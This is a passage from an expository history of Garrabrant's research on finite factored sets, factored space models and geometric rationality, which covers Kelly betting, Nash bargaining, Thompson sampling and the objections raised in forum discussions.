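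Mayer confirmed the first guess in 2023, posting a reformulation of the theory in July, a counterexample and a workable definition of history in October, and the theorem in November. Defining history was the hard part. Suppose the two factors are numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, the answer to "Is the first number exactly 0.5?" depends on the first factor. But the answer is "no" with probability 1, so it carries no information and its history should be empty.

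In *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* (2023), Mayer defines history using probability, which the 2021 definition did not. Roughly, a factor belongs to an event's history if the event's conditional probability depends on that factor. Mayer showed that it is enough to check this condition for one distribution that respects the factorization, and hoped to find a version that does not use probability.

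Infinitely many factors cause a different problem, because the events that can be ignored as having probability zero then depend on the distribution. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, half the tosses land heads in the long run, with probability 1. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the same event has probability 0. This cannot happen with a finite number of tosses, because any sequence that is possible with one coin is possible with the other. Considering only questions with finite histories avoids the problem, but Mayer notes that this rules out continuous time, which was also on Garrabrant's list.

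A commenter welcomed the theorem but thought the post should name a concrete problem that it solves and the finite version could not.

Mayer's general theory, published on 1 December 2024, also lets a history vary with the outcome. An example Garrabrant gave in 2021 shows why this is useful. Someone tosses a coin, then rolls a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails, so there are 16 possible outcomes. Garrabrant's factored set has three factors, the coin and the two dice, and so 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 elements, each of which also records what the unrolled die would have shown. The history of the number rolled contains all three factors. Given the result of the toss, it contains only the die that was rolled.

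In Mayer's version, the independence of the factors guarantees that two variables are independent given a third exactly when, with probability 1, their histories given the third share no factor.

### Factored space models

Two days later Garrabrant, Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell published a version of the theory for researchers who use causal graphs, which they revised on 20 December. In the 2021 theory, one starts with a bare set and looks for ways to factor it, whereas in the new version one starts with a space that is already a product of independent components and treats every quantity as a function on that space. They call this a factored space model, and in it structural independence replaces conditional orthogonality.

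They argue that causal graphs work best when the relevant variables are already known and all at the same level of detail. But the data may be the pixels of an image, while the interesting variables are the positions of objects, which are functions of the pixels. When some variables determine others, generally no graph satisfies two standard assumptions at once. The Markov condition requires every independence that the graph implies to hold in the data, and faithfulness requires the graph to imply every independence in the data.

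A small example is the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit, and a shop's ice cream sales. Given the Celsius temperature, sales are independent of the Fahrenheit temperature, so by faithfulness the graph can have no arrow between Fahrenheit and sales. The same argument rules out an arrow between Celsius and sales. Sales are then unconnected to anything, so the Markov condition makes them independent of the temperature, which is false.

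Garrabrant had already pointed to the source of the trouble in his talk. Conditional orthogonality obeys all but one of the rules that d-separation obeys. Under the missing rule, in this case, if sales were independent of Celsius given Fahrenheit, and of Fahrenheit given Celsius, they would be independent of both together. He argued that this rule was undesirable.

A factored space for the shop has two components, the temperature and everything else that affects sales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same history, which contains only the temperature. The history of sales contains both components, so sales depend on the temperature. Given the Celsius figure, the history of the Fahrenheit figure is empty, so the Fahrenheit figure is structurally independent of sales. The space can also represent vaguer variables, such as whether it is warmer than 20 degrees. Given only that it is, the histories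 of the Fahrenheit figure and sales both contain the temperature, so the two are still dependent.

The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the components independent. It generalises the classical theorem that variables in a graph are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph.

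This is a stronger case for replacing causal graphs than the one in the 2021 talk, because the conflict between the two assumptions is a known defect and the new definition avoids it. But the theorem establishes only which independences follow from a given structure, not how to find that structure in data.

### Computing an order in time

An order in time counts as inferred only if it holds in all of the infinitely many factored sets that fit the data, and it was unclear whether a program could always check this. When a reader asked for open problems in combinatorics, Garrabrant explained that only finitely many models of a given set of outcomes differ in ways that matter, so models above some size add nothing new. If someone could compute a limit on that size, a program could check every model up to that limit.

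He gave three other problems. One was the theorem that Mayer later proved. Another was to write a program that infers time efficiently in small examples, which he expected to be very intractable without new mathematics. The last was to find rules that identify exactly which collections of orthogonality claims some factored set satisfies. The forum's list of posts on factored sets includes no later post devoted to any of the three remaining problems. A contributor explaining the method to another reader thought a formal procedure for finding these relationships probably existed, but did not know whether anyone had written it up.

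Garrabrant also had an idea for dealing with probabilities of one half, which can make a factored set impossible. In a factored set, a question that is orthogonal to each of two others is always orthogonal to the two combined. When two fair coins are flipped, however, the first is independent of the second and of whether they match, but not of those two combined.

As a remedy, he proposed adding symmetries to a factored set. A symmetry that swaps heads and tails would make the coin fair by design. A symmetry that swaps two factors would give them the same probabilities, as in repeated trials of one experiment. Independence could then come from symmetry as well as from separate histories, so the fundamental theorem would no longer cover every case. Garrabrant called this an awesome research direction, but the list has no post on it.

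No one has produced the category-theoretic version that Garrabrant thought possible. He joked in the talk that if he were better he would be giving a category theory talk, and he believed orthogonality would have a natural definition there. One reader tried to derive the main notions as examples of a single standard construction, which worked for the simpler notions but not for history.

### Observation and counterfactuals

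Garrabrant himself did further work on embedded agents, defining what it means for an agent to observe the answer to a question, as well as an event. To observe the answer, the agent's choice must be orthogonal to the question and must divide into separate plans, one for each answer, so that each plan makes no difference when its answer is false.

Suppose an agent raises its left or right hand without seeing how a coin landed. Its choice has only two values, so if we divided it into a plan for heads and a plan for tails, one plan would have to be the whole choice. The whole choice makes a difference after both heads and tails, so the agent does not observe the coin. If the agent looks at the coin first, it has four policies, which divide into a plan for heads and a plan for tails.

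Causal graphs also have an operation for interventions. To find out what would happen if somebody set a variable to some value, one fixes the value and deletes the arrows into the variable. In March 2022 Chris van Merwijk asked on the forum what the equivalent was for factored sets. For a single factor, the obvious answer is to change that factor and leave the others alone.

Other counterfactual questions are harder. Suppose the sprinkler was off and it did not rain. What would have happened if the pavement had been wet? Either the sprinkler or the rain could have wet it, and the pavement would be slippery in both cases, so a question about slipperiness has a definite answer. But only rain can reach the neighbour's lawn, so the lawn would be wet if it had rained and dry if the sprinkler had been on instead. Garrabrant's 2021 list includes the problem of when such questions make sense, which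 he called counterfactability, and he published a post with that title in November 2022. The forum's list has no later post on some of his other projects, such as using a logical inductor's prices to work out which mathematical facts come first.

### What factored sets add to causal graphs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared factored sets with causal graphs in the comments under the talk. He pointed out that the two fit exactly the same data if the graphs may include hidden sources of noise and variables that are deterministic functions of others.

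Christiano thought the advantage of finite factored sets was in their definitions. If a graph can contain hidden sources and deterministic links, everything we observe might be a function of a few independent sources. In that case, no observed variable would cause any other, and d-separation would give wrong answers, but history would still order the observed variables. Christiano could not think of a good alternative to these definitions, and said he would reconsider if somebody found a case where they felt wrong.

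He disliked the name because it draws attention to the choice of factors. He thought the real change was replacing the arrows between variables with arbitrary functions of the hidden sources, and he would have introduced the theory that way. Garrabrant agreed that such an introduction might suit people who learn graphs from data, but he would then have thrown the graphs away. He was more interested in using factored sets to model agents than in inferring time from statistics.

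The reader who had proposed the example of Alice, Bob and the envelopes pressed Garrabrant on what "before" means. In a new version, Alice opens four envelopes and tells Bob what is in three of them, and Bob opens seven more. Alice's knowledge is not before Bob's, because he never learns what is in the fourth. If she later forgets what was in it, her knowledge then counts as before his, as if she had gone back in time.

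Garrabrant accepted that his order can disagree with physical time. Because he equates a variable with its information, what Alice knows after forgetting is a different, less detailed variable and can have a different place in the order. Christiano suggested that the example seems odd because we imagine changing what Alice perceives without changing the envelopes, which is impossible if her perception is perfect in every possible world.

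The reader then asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant replied. One suggestion was that if somebody could draw a causal graph that included X and Y, with no deterministic links and no coincidental independences, it would have a path from X to Y.

The telephone line, the theory's simplest example, does not meet those conditions. In a graph with only the sent and received bits, the line flips a 0 exactly as often as a 1 only by coincidence. Adding the flip as a third variable removes the coincidence but makes the received bit a deterministic function of the sent bit and the flip. The example shows that the method can put two bits in order, but this suggestion does not provide a use for that order.

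Another reader noted that statisticians already had ways to infer a direction from two variables. If Y is roughly a multiple of X, and the errors in predicting Y from X are independent of X, then Y is probably downstream of X. In the telephone example, the flip corresponds to the error. Garrabrant's claim to go beyond Pearl's methods is still correct.

A third objection was about the hidden factors. Independence is a property of the data, but orthogonality is defined only after someone assumes independent sources and a function that turns them into observations. The reader saw no reason to assume them, and suspected that telling real orthogonality from coincidence would require a ranking of functions by naturalness. With such a ranking, one might be able to define "before" directly. Garrabrant answered that the theorem about d-separation has the same form, and that he usually had in mind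 a single distribution with no coincidences.

If the laws of physics are reversible, a system's final state determines its initial state, so a factorization could just as well start from the final state. That leaves the direction of time unexplained. Garrabrant answered that the initial state is special because its parts are independent. He described a system of two cells in which the first never changes, and at each step the second switches on if the two cells differ and off if they match.

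Suppose each cell independently has a 90% chance of starting on. After one step, the second cell is on 18% of the time. If the cells were still independent, both would be on 16.2% of the time, but they are both on only 9% of the time.

A reader worried that the method would find independence everywhere in a system with many parts, such as a gas, because the connections spread out until nothing seems related to anything else. Garrabrant replied that these independences are only approximate. The method therefore excludes them in principle, but a researcher with a limited sample often could not tell them from exact ones. If two outcomes have probabilities of 9% and 9.1%, for example, it takes about 720,000 trials for the difference between their frequencies to reach twice its standard error.

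### Introductions, and the question of real data

Several people wrote introductions. Filan posted two examples of conditional orthogonality in July 2021, and Thomas Kehrenberg explored toy examples in March 2022. Wache's illustrated guide, published that December, compares a variable's history to its ancestors in a causal graph. It has 189 points from readers' votes, compared with 157 for the talk. In early 2024 J Bostock wrote two posts on getting from finite factors back to Bayes nets, the graphs that Pearl's causal methods build on.

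Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the forum copy of MIRI's talk for the site's annual review of 2021. He had thought about factored sets a good deal but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, and was not sure why. He suspected that his dislike of combinatorics was part of the reason. Garrabrant recommended a post on translating between factored sets and Pearl's diagrams.

The most obvious application is causal representation learning, in which researchers try to find the variables for a causal model in raw data such as images. David Reber proposed this in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* (January 2023). He became interested because Garrabrant had complained that Pearl's methods take the list of variables as given. His question drew three comments. No post on the forum's list presents an application to real data, although the list would miss work published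 elsewhere.

Other researchers have used Pearl's models to work on the same problem. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) looks for a small number of high-level factors through which low-level measurements affect one another. Each factor is a deterministic function of many measurements.

Suppose 1,000 measurements influence 1,000 others, but only through 10 factors. A table of which measurement influences which has a million yes-or-no entries, but two tables with 20,000 entries in all are enough to reconstruct it. One records which measurements influence each factor, and the other which measurements each factor affects. Under certain assumptions, splitting the large table this way recovers the factors, up to simple changes in how one expresses them, and further assumptions make it possible to recover the causal model that connects them.

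The method avoids the conflict over deterministic variables by using two models, one for the measurements and one for the factors. If one knew the process that generated the data, the model of the factors would be a valid simplification of the model of the measurements. A factored space would represent both measurements and factors in a single model, but the two-model method includes a procedure for finding the factors.

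## 2022: geometric rationality

Garrabrant had come to doubt one of the aims of finite factored sets before Mayer extended the theory. In October 2022, he wrote in *Boundaries vs Frames* that he had largely been trying to find the one true factorization underlying the world, and that he no longer expected things to be so simple. He published one more speculative post on factored sets on 7 November. Two weeks later he began a series on how to choose when one's possible futures, goals or companions favor different choices.

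*Geometric Rationality* is a series of eight posts that Garrabrant published between 21 November and 21 December 2022. He uses the name for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation, a kind of average. He had meant to work out more of the theory before writing about it, but that November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. Garrabrant thought the movement's members suddenly needed these ideas, so he wrote the series in about a week. It contains few theorems and argues mostly by showing that one operation lies behind several familiar methods.

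### Multiplying instead of adding

The ordinary expectation of a gamble is the probability-weighted sum used in expected utility. To find the geometric expectation, one instead raises each result to the power of its probability and multiplies these powers together. For results x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

Suppose a fair coin doubles a person's $100 on heads and halves it on tails. The ordinary expectation is 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $50 = $125, so the gamble looks favorable. The geometric expectation is the square root of 200 × 50, or $100, which is what she started with, so by this measure playing is no better than not playing.

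If she plays 100 times and gets 50 heads, she ends with the $100 she started with. The ordinary expectation of her final wealth is about $490 billion, but nearly all of that comes from results with around 80 heads, which almost never happen.

If any possible result is zero, the geometric expectation is zero, however unlikely that result is. Someone who maximises it will therefore never risk everything if she has an alternative that is sure to leave her with something.

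The geometric expectation equals the exponential of the expected logarithm, so maximising either leads to the same choice. Garrabrant prefers the geometric expectation because it gives an answer in dollars, and he doesn't know what a "log dollar" would be. He thinks people take logarithms mainly because they are more used to adding than to multiplying.

### Kelly betting

Suppose she can instead bet any part of her $100, at even odds, on a coin that she thinks has a 60% chance of landing heads. If she stakes x dollars on heads, the geometric expectation of her wealth is (100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4. It is largest when 0.6/(100 + x) = 0.4/(100 − x), which gives x = 20.

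| Stake on heads | Ordinary expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100.00 |
| $20 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $60 | $112 | $91.90 |
| $100 | $120 | $0 |

This strategy is called Kelly betting, after John Kelly, who proposed it in 1956. The usual argument for it is that a Kelly bettor will, with probability 1, eventually become richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses another rule (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, 2012). Somebody who stakes everything on each of ten flips has a 0.6% chance of ending with $102,400, and otherwise ends with nothing. A Kelly bettor who wins six of the ten has about $122.

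Garrabrant wanted an argument that also applies to a single bet. Before the coin lands, the bettor has two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. He suggests treating them as part-owners of her $100 in proportion to their probabilities. The first owns $60 and bets it on heads, and the second owns $40 and bets it on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a $20 bet on heads. If she stakes all $100 on heads, she has in effect taken the second self's money because the first is more likely to exist.

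This way of betting has the advantage that several bettors can be treated either as separate people or as one, with the same result. Suppose a friend also has $100 and thinks the coin has a 90% chance of tails. By the same rule he bets $80 on tails, so together they bet a net $60 on tails. A third person has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a probability of 65% and also bets $60 on it. If all three had instead staked everything on the side they thought likelier, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third person would have put $200 on tails.

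The pair's net bet still matches the third bettor's after the flip. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has $120 and the friend has $20, so on the next flip they bet $24 on heads and $16 on tails, a net $8 on heads. The third bettor has $140. By Bayes' theorem, she now gives her 60% forecast for heads six times as much weight as her 10% forecast. Her probability of heads is therefore 37/70, or about 53%, and her Kelly bet is also $8 on heads.

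Some gamblers bet only half the Kelly amount, and the usual explanation is caution. Garrabrant suggests thinking of a half-Kelly bettor as two people who each own half the money. One makes the Kelly bet, and the other trusts the market and doesn't bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues had proved a similar equivalence. If the market gives heads a 50% chance, a half-Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 60% stakes the same amount as a full Kelly bettor who believes it is 55%.

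### Bargaining without knowing who one is

The same maximisation can settle disagreements between people. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose a holiday together and may decide by any lottery, such as a coin toss. On some scale, Ann values the beach at 10 and the mountains at 0, while Ben values the beach at 0 and the mountains at 1.

A utilitarian adds up their utilities and chooses the beach. An egalitarian makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, and so picks a lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of the beach, which gives each of them an expected utility of 10/11. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no common unit across people, so Ben's preferences would be the same if his utility for the mountains were 1,000. With that number, the utilitarian switches to the mountains and the egalitarian gives the beach a chance of about 99%.

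In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of the two people's utilities. If p is the chance of the beach, the product is 10p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the product is still largest at p = 0.5.

Garrabrant reads this as a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where someone decides for a group without knowing which member she is. She computes each member's ordinary expected utility, then takes the geometric expectation over who she might be. She gives larger exponents to the utilities of members she is more likely to be.

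He also shows that Nash's solution satisfies both of the other rules if utilities are rescaled so that everyone gets exactly 1 under it. Ann then values the beach at 2, Ben values the mountains at 2, and a fair coin gives each of them 1. With these units, the coin toss is the egalitarian choice, and no lottery does better by the utilitarian standard.

The proof works for any number of people. The slope of the logarithm at 1 is 1, so a small change in utilities near 1 changes the average logarithm by almost exactly as much as it changes the average utility. If another option gave a higher average utility, moving slightly towards it would raise the average logarithm, but Nash's solution already maximizes that. No option can raise the worst-off person above 1 either, because that would also raise the average.

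Economists had already studied Nash's solution as a compromise between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proved that it leans towards the utilitarian side. Garrabrant adds the connection with betting.

That connection shows how to bet when the odds are unfair. Suppose the bettor wins only 95 cents for each dollar she stakes. If her two possible selves bet $60 on heads and $40 on tails, she ends with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Betting on both sides now wastes money, so Garrabrant has the two selves bargain by Nash's method. They agree on a single bet of $17.89 on heads, which still leaves her with $117 after heads but raises the amount after tails to $82.11, so the tails self gets all the savings. This is also the ordinary Kelly bet at those odds.

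Nash's solution needs a zero point for each person, such as the outcome if they fail to agree. Garrabrant had no general method for choosing one.

### Thompson sampling

An agent that learns by acting has to decide how often to try an action it currently thinks is second best. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and takes the action that hypothesis recommends.

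Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of 70% recommend action A, and the rest recommend B. If the agent chooses A with probability q, the geometric expectation of its chance of taking the best action is q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3, which is largest at q = 0.7. Each hypothesis therefore influences the choice in proportion to its probability. Maximising the ordinary expectation, 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), gives q = 1, so the agent always chooses A and the hypotheses recommending B have no influence.

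Garrabrant argues that this rule explores the right amount. Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to a false hypothesis that a useful action will get it eaten by wolves, and 10% to the truth. If it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, it may never try the useful one, and so never find out that there are no wolves. The usual remedy is to have it act at random a fixed fraction of the time, but then it keeps making random mistakes forever.

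Making the random actions rarer over time, say with probability 1/n on day n, doesn't solve the problem. The false hypothesis might predict wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. From day 1,024 onwards, the chance that the agent acts at random on any of those days is only about 0.2%. A Thompson sampler tries the action on each such day with a probability of at least 10% until it learns that the hypothesis is false, so the chance that it goes fifty such days without trying the action is at most about 0.5%. Once it has learned this, the hypotheses agree and it stops exploring. The argument depends on the agent getting reliable feedback every day and being able to recover from a bad result.

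A hypothesis also can't gain influence by predicting an enormous reward, because its share depends only on its probability. The agent still uses the ordinary expectation within each hypothesis to find the best action, and uses the geometric expectation only between hypotheses. Nash bargaining has the same two levels, with ordinary expectations within each person. Garrabrant describes a boundary between the levels, inside which the parts may exploit one another for the good of the whole. Where to draw it depends on the case. An agent ignores its minorities if the groups are too large, and hardly maximises anything if they are too small.

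### Bayesian updating

Garrabrant presents beliefs as the least controversial application of geometric rationality. Suppose someone gives sun a 50% chance, cloud 30% and rain 20%, and has to choose new credences without learning anything. If she maximises the geometric expectation of the probability she gives to the true weather, she keeps the same numbers. If she maximises the ordinary expectation, she puts 100% on sun, which nobody recommends.

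Now she learns that it isn't sunny. Giving sun a credence of 0 would make every geometric expectation 0, so Garrabrant has her put at least 99% on cloud and rain together, then 99.9%, and so on towards 100%. At each step the best ratio of cloud to rain is 3 to 2, so her credences approach 60% for cloud and 40% for rain, matching Bayes' theorem.

He concedes that this is a needlessly complicated route to Bayes' theorem. It is useful for updates that the theorem doesn't cover, such as learning that two things are independent. Suppose someone's credences about tomorrow are as follows.

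| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| She carries an umbrella | 25% | 10% |
| She doesn't | 5% | 60% |

Given that she carries the umbrella, the chance of rain is 25/35, or about 71%. If she requires the umbrella and the weather to be independent in her new credences, the geometric rule multiplies her total credence in carrying the umbrella by her total credence in rain, which gives rain with an umbrella 35% × 30% = 10.5%. The chance of rain is then 30% whether or not she carries the umbrella. Garrabrant suggests that an agent could use this kind of update to think about the effects of its own choice without treating the choice as evidence about its causes.

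### Video games and saving the world

The methods also apply to a person whose goals conflict. In Garrabrant's example, two thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The agent may be in any of five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work in world 5 is five times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1.

Let p₁ to p₅ be the fractions of its time that the agent spends working in each of the five worlds. The first goal's utility is proportional to S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, and the second's is V = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅), the total amount of play. The agent should maximise S^(2/3) × V^(1/3), which is equivalent to maximising S² × V.

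Adding a small amount of work in world i raises S by i times that amount and lowers V by that amount. Since S counts twice in the product, the extra work is worthwhile when 2i/S > 1/V, which means i > S/(2V). The agent should therefore work in the high-numbered worlds and play in the low-numbered ones. If it works full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5, then S = 12, V = 2 and S/(2V) = 3. Work is better in worlds 4 and 5, play is better in worlds 1 and 2, and in world 3 the gain from the last hour of work equals the loss, so this is the optimum.

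Both goals do better than if the agent worked two thirds of the time in every world, which would give S = 10 and V = 1⅔. But the agent never plays in world 5, and Garrabrant thinks this gets the wish to play wrong. Someone may care equally about saving every possible world, while the part of her that wants to play cares only about playing in this one.

He therefore splits that part into five, each with weight 1/15 and each caring only about play in its own world. The optimal policy is then to work a fraction (i − 1)/i of the time in world i.

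| World | Work, if play anywhere counts | Work, if only play in this world counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

The second policy does as much to save the world as working two thirds of the time in every world, since S is again 10, and it leaves 37% more time for play. An agent in world 5 still works more than two thirds of its time, but it has no reason to give up play altogether.

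### A couple choosing a city

Ann and Ben prefer a coin toss to either holiday. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, so Ann and Ben must break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions for preferences. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. It requires that a person's preference between any two lotteries A and B stays the same when each is replaced by a gamble that gives a third lottery C with the same probability p, below 1, and otherwise gives the original lottery.

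His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the choice is only between Atlanta and Boston, the couple prefers Boston. Suppose Bob has an 80% chance of the job, and they will move to California if he gets it. If they plan on Boston as the alternative, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 8.6, for a product of 17.2. If they plan on Atlanta, the utilities are 2.4 and 8.2, for a product of 19.68. They therefore plan on Atlanta, which breaks the axiom. Bob already does well in the likely case that he gets the job, so it seems fair to let Alice choose the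 city if he doesn't.

The standard objection is that this lets a bookmaker take their money. After Bob fails to get the job, the bookmaker offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they still preferred Boston, they would pay for a change they could have made for free.

Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down. They are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned which case they were in. They count Bob's good fortune in the worlds where he got the job, even though they now know that this isn't one of them. Garrabrant thinks they should do the same if the offer fell through unexpectedly and they had never planned for that case. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, is based on acting this way, and Garrabrant had been interested in the theory for years. In *Universal Inductors*, a post he wrote just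 after the logical induction paper, he said he was turning to a version of it for logical uncertainty.

The reply shows only that a couple with these preferences need not lose money. Whether the preferences are reasonable depends on whether fairness between Alice and Bob should take account of things that did not happen.

For this argument, Garrabrant defined geometric rationality more exactly. Preferences between lotteries are geometrically rational if some probability distribution over utility functions exists for which the preferred lottery always has the higher geometric expectation of expected utility. If the distribution puts all its weight on one utility function, this reduces to ordinary expected utility. He had also used a distribution over utility functions a month earlier in *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, where a voting method takes one as input along with a set of candidates.

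In April 2023, in *Concave Utility Question*, Garrabrant looked for axioms weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's that do not require independence. One of them requires a mixture of two lotteries to be at least as good as the worse of the two. He hoped to prove that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if she maximises some concave score, meaning one whose rate of increase never rises along a straight line from one lottery to another. Geometrically rational preferences always have such a score.

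Garrabrant showed with a counterexample that the answer was no. Take lotteries between two outcomes, and let x be the probability of the first outcome. The score rises until x is 1/3, levels off for an instant, rises again to a peak at 7/12 and then falls. A concave score cannot level off and then rise. Stretching the scale at that value can remove the pause, but the score passes through the same value on its way down, at x = 2/3. The stretching makes the fall infinitely steep there and less steep afterward, which isn't concave either. Garrabrant doubted that any simple set of axioms would avoid this problem.

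### Why people stopped multiplying

Garrabrant suspects that people are naturally inclined to geometric rationality. Kelly bettors end up with nearly all the money in the long run, so evolution might favour something like Kelly betting, and people tend to avoid risk. They also often choose an option about as frequently as it turns out to be best, as a Thompson sampler does. He had not studied the data and called some of his arguments weak.

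He claims more specifically that the culture of LessWrong and effective altruism had talked people out of these habits. He gives four reasons. Many members expected the world to soon end or change completely, so arguments about the long run seemed irrelevant. They thought they would probably fail to save the world, which made long shots attractive. They believed that rational agents must have utility functions, so they considered a preference for a fair lottery a mistake. And they cared about very large totals.

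The last reason is the most closely related to FTX. Suppose a donor with $100 will give all her money to a movement that has $10 million. To maximize the geometric expectation of the movement's wealth, she should use that wealth to size her bet on the 60% coin. The Kelly stake for $10 million is $2 million, so she should bet her whole $100. But if the $10 million belongs to 100,000 such donors who all reason this way about the same coin, the movement stakes everything on one flip. Garrabrant answers that people whose decisions are strongly correlated should not treat everyone else's money as fixed.

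He also answers the other reasons. His argument from fairness between possible selves applies even to a last bet. People who think they are likely to fail should hope they are wrong, and if they are, reckless gambles could do a lot of damage. He ended the series by admitting that he had no complete theory, only a reaction to one he considered flawed.

### What came from the earlier frameworks

The posts use no theorem about Cartesian frames or finite factored sets. The post on Thompson sampling uses the agent-environment model, which Cartesian frames were meant to replace. Garrabrant hoped that a better understanding of boundaries would explain where the zero points in Nash bargaining come from, but he took this no further.

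The couple's refusal to switch cities resembles counterfactual mugging, a case from the work on factored sets. In that case, what the agent does after tails affects what it would have received after heads, so it does not count as observing the tails. But nothing the couple does in Atlanta or Boston changes what would have happened in California, so by Garrabrant's earlier definition they do observe that Bob lost the job. Only their idea of fairness connects the two outcomes.

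Logical induction is more closely related to geometric rationality. Demski had explored the link with betting before the series appeared. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, he recalls Garrabrant privately sharing a loose conjecture that some class of cooperative agents would bet their influence by Kelly's rule. Demski found an argument for something similar in a theorem of Critch's about an AI that serves several people with different beliefs. If the AI's policy can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another, the AI acts as if it gives each person's preferences a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 60% while the other gives it 10%. If the event happens, their weights will be in the ratio 6 to 1, the same as the two bettors' money.

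Beygelzimer and colleagues proved the corresponding result for markets. If every trader bets by Kelly's rule, the price is the average of their probabilities weighted by their wealth, and each outcome redistributes the wealth by Bayes' theorem. With the same two people as traders, the price starts at 35 cents. After the event happens, the first trader owns six sevenths of the money, and the price for a second such event is about 53 cents.

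They also proved that no trader can outperform the market by much. Total wealth never grows, so a trader who starts with a hundredth of it can never multiply her money more than a hundredfold. Garrabrant and colleagues limit their traders' winnings in much the same way, but their traders have fixed weights, whereas a market of Kelly bettors learns by giving more weight to those who win. The Kelly market also requires each bet to pay out before the next one, so it can't handle sentences that will never be proved or disproved, which a logical inductor must still price.

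## 2022 to 2026: objections to geometric rationality and its later readers

When a reader praised the series for its "solid theoretical grounding", Garrabrant answered that he had put related ideas together but had not really given them a good grounding. He also conceded that a Kelly bettor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Geometric rationality departs from expected utility when an agent combines several utility functions, as a couple must, and most of the objections concern that case.

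### Where to put the zero

Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities never changes which option has the highest total, but it can change which has the highest product. Multiplying therefore needs a zero point, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't have one. Money has a natural zero, but as one reader pointed out, most things a person might want to maximise can be negative. If one option leaves two people each 3 worse off and another leaves them each 2 better off, the products are 9 and 4, so maximising the product would mean choosing the harmful option.

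Nash avoided this by excluding options that leave anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement. If two people fail to agree, it is fairly clear that each goes their own way. But if three people fail to agree, two of them might carry on without the third, so the zero point depends on which factions would form.

The choice of zero point matters even when every utility is positive. Suppose someone can have a utility of 4 for sure or an even chance of 1 or 9. The geometric expectation of the gamble is 3, so she takes the 4. If a benefit she will receive either way adds 100 to every utility, the gamble is worth about 104.9, and she prefers it to a certain 104.

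It is also unclear what the utility numbers measure. In the comments on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* (2024), the poster explained that "utility" in the post meant how good an outcome is. A reader replied that any argument for multiplying such numbers depends on how one assigns them, and that ordinary averaging would be right if they were already logarithms.

The best reply is that some problems do have a zero point. One commenter imagined an agent completing a puzzle with two missing pieces, with a different part of the agent looking for each piece. The puzzle is complete only if both parts succeed. If their chances of success are independent, the agent's chance is the product of the two, and zero means no chance. The commenter could not extend the example to parts with unequal weights.

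### What to average and what to multiply

Thompson sampling also gets its zero point from probabilities, because the utility it assigns under each hypothesis depends only on the probability that the agent takes the best action under that hypothesis. A commenter gave an example of the harm this can do. A suitcase has a lock with a six-digit code, and on each turn the agent can guess the code or pass. A right guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth 1, and passing is worth 9. Suppose also that a wrong guess has no value as information.

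If the agent treats each of the million codes as a separate hypothesis, the best action under each hypothesis is to guess its code. The agent then guesses every turn, for an expected utility of about 1. If it treats the code as a random event within a single hypothesis, it passes and gets 9. The result depends on which uncertainty the agent treats as between hypotheses and which as within one, and the theory has no rule for deciding this.

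The commenter blamed the step in which each hypothesis picks its favourite action, not the geometric average. Garrabrant agreed that the two are separate. The hypotheses could instead bargain directly over utility, but the answer would then depend again on where zero utility is set. He kept the favourite-action step because it gave him "a semi-principled place to put the 0".

Two readers suggested taking an ordinary average when members share a common measure of value, so that one would accept a loss for another's larger gain, and multiplying when they don't. They were less sure how this applies to one person's competing beliefs. One found it strange to call such beliefs incommensurable, while the other thought two good but very different pictures of the world might be incommensurable.

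### Keeping to a plan

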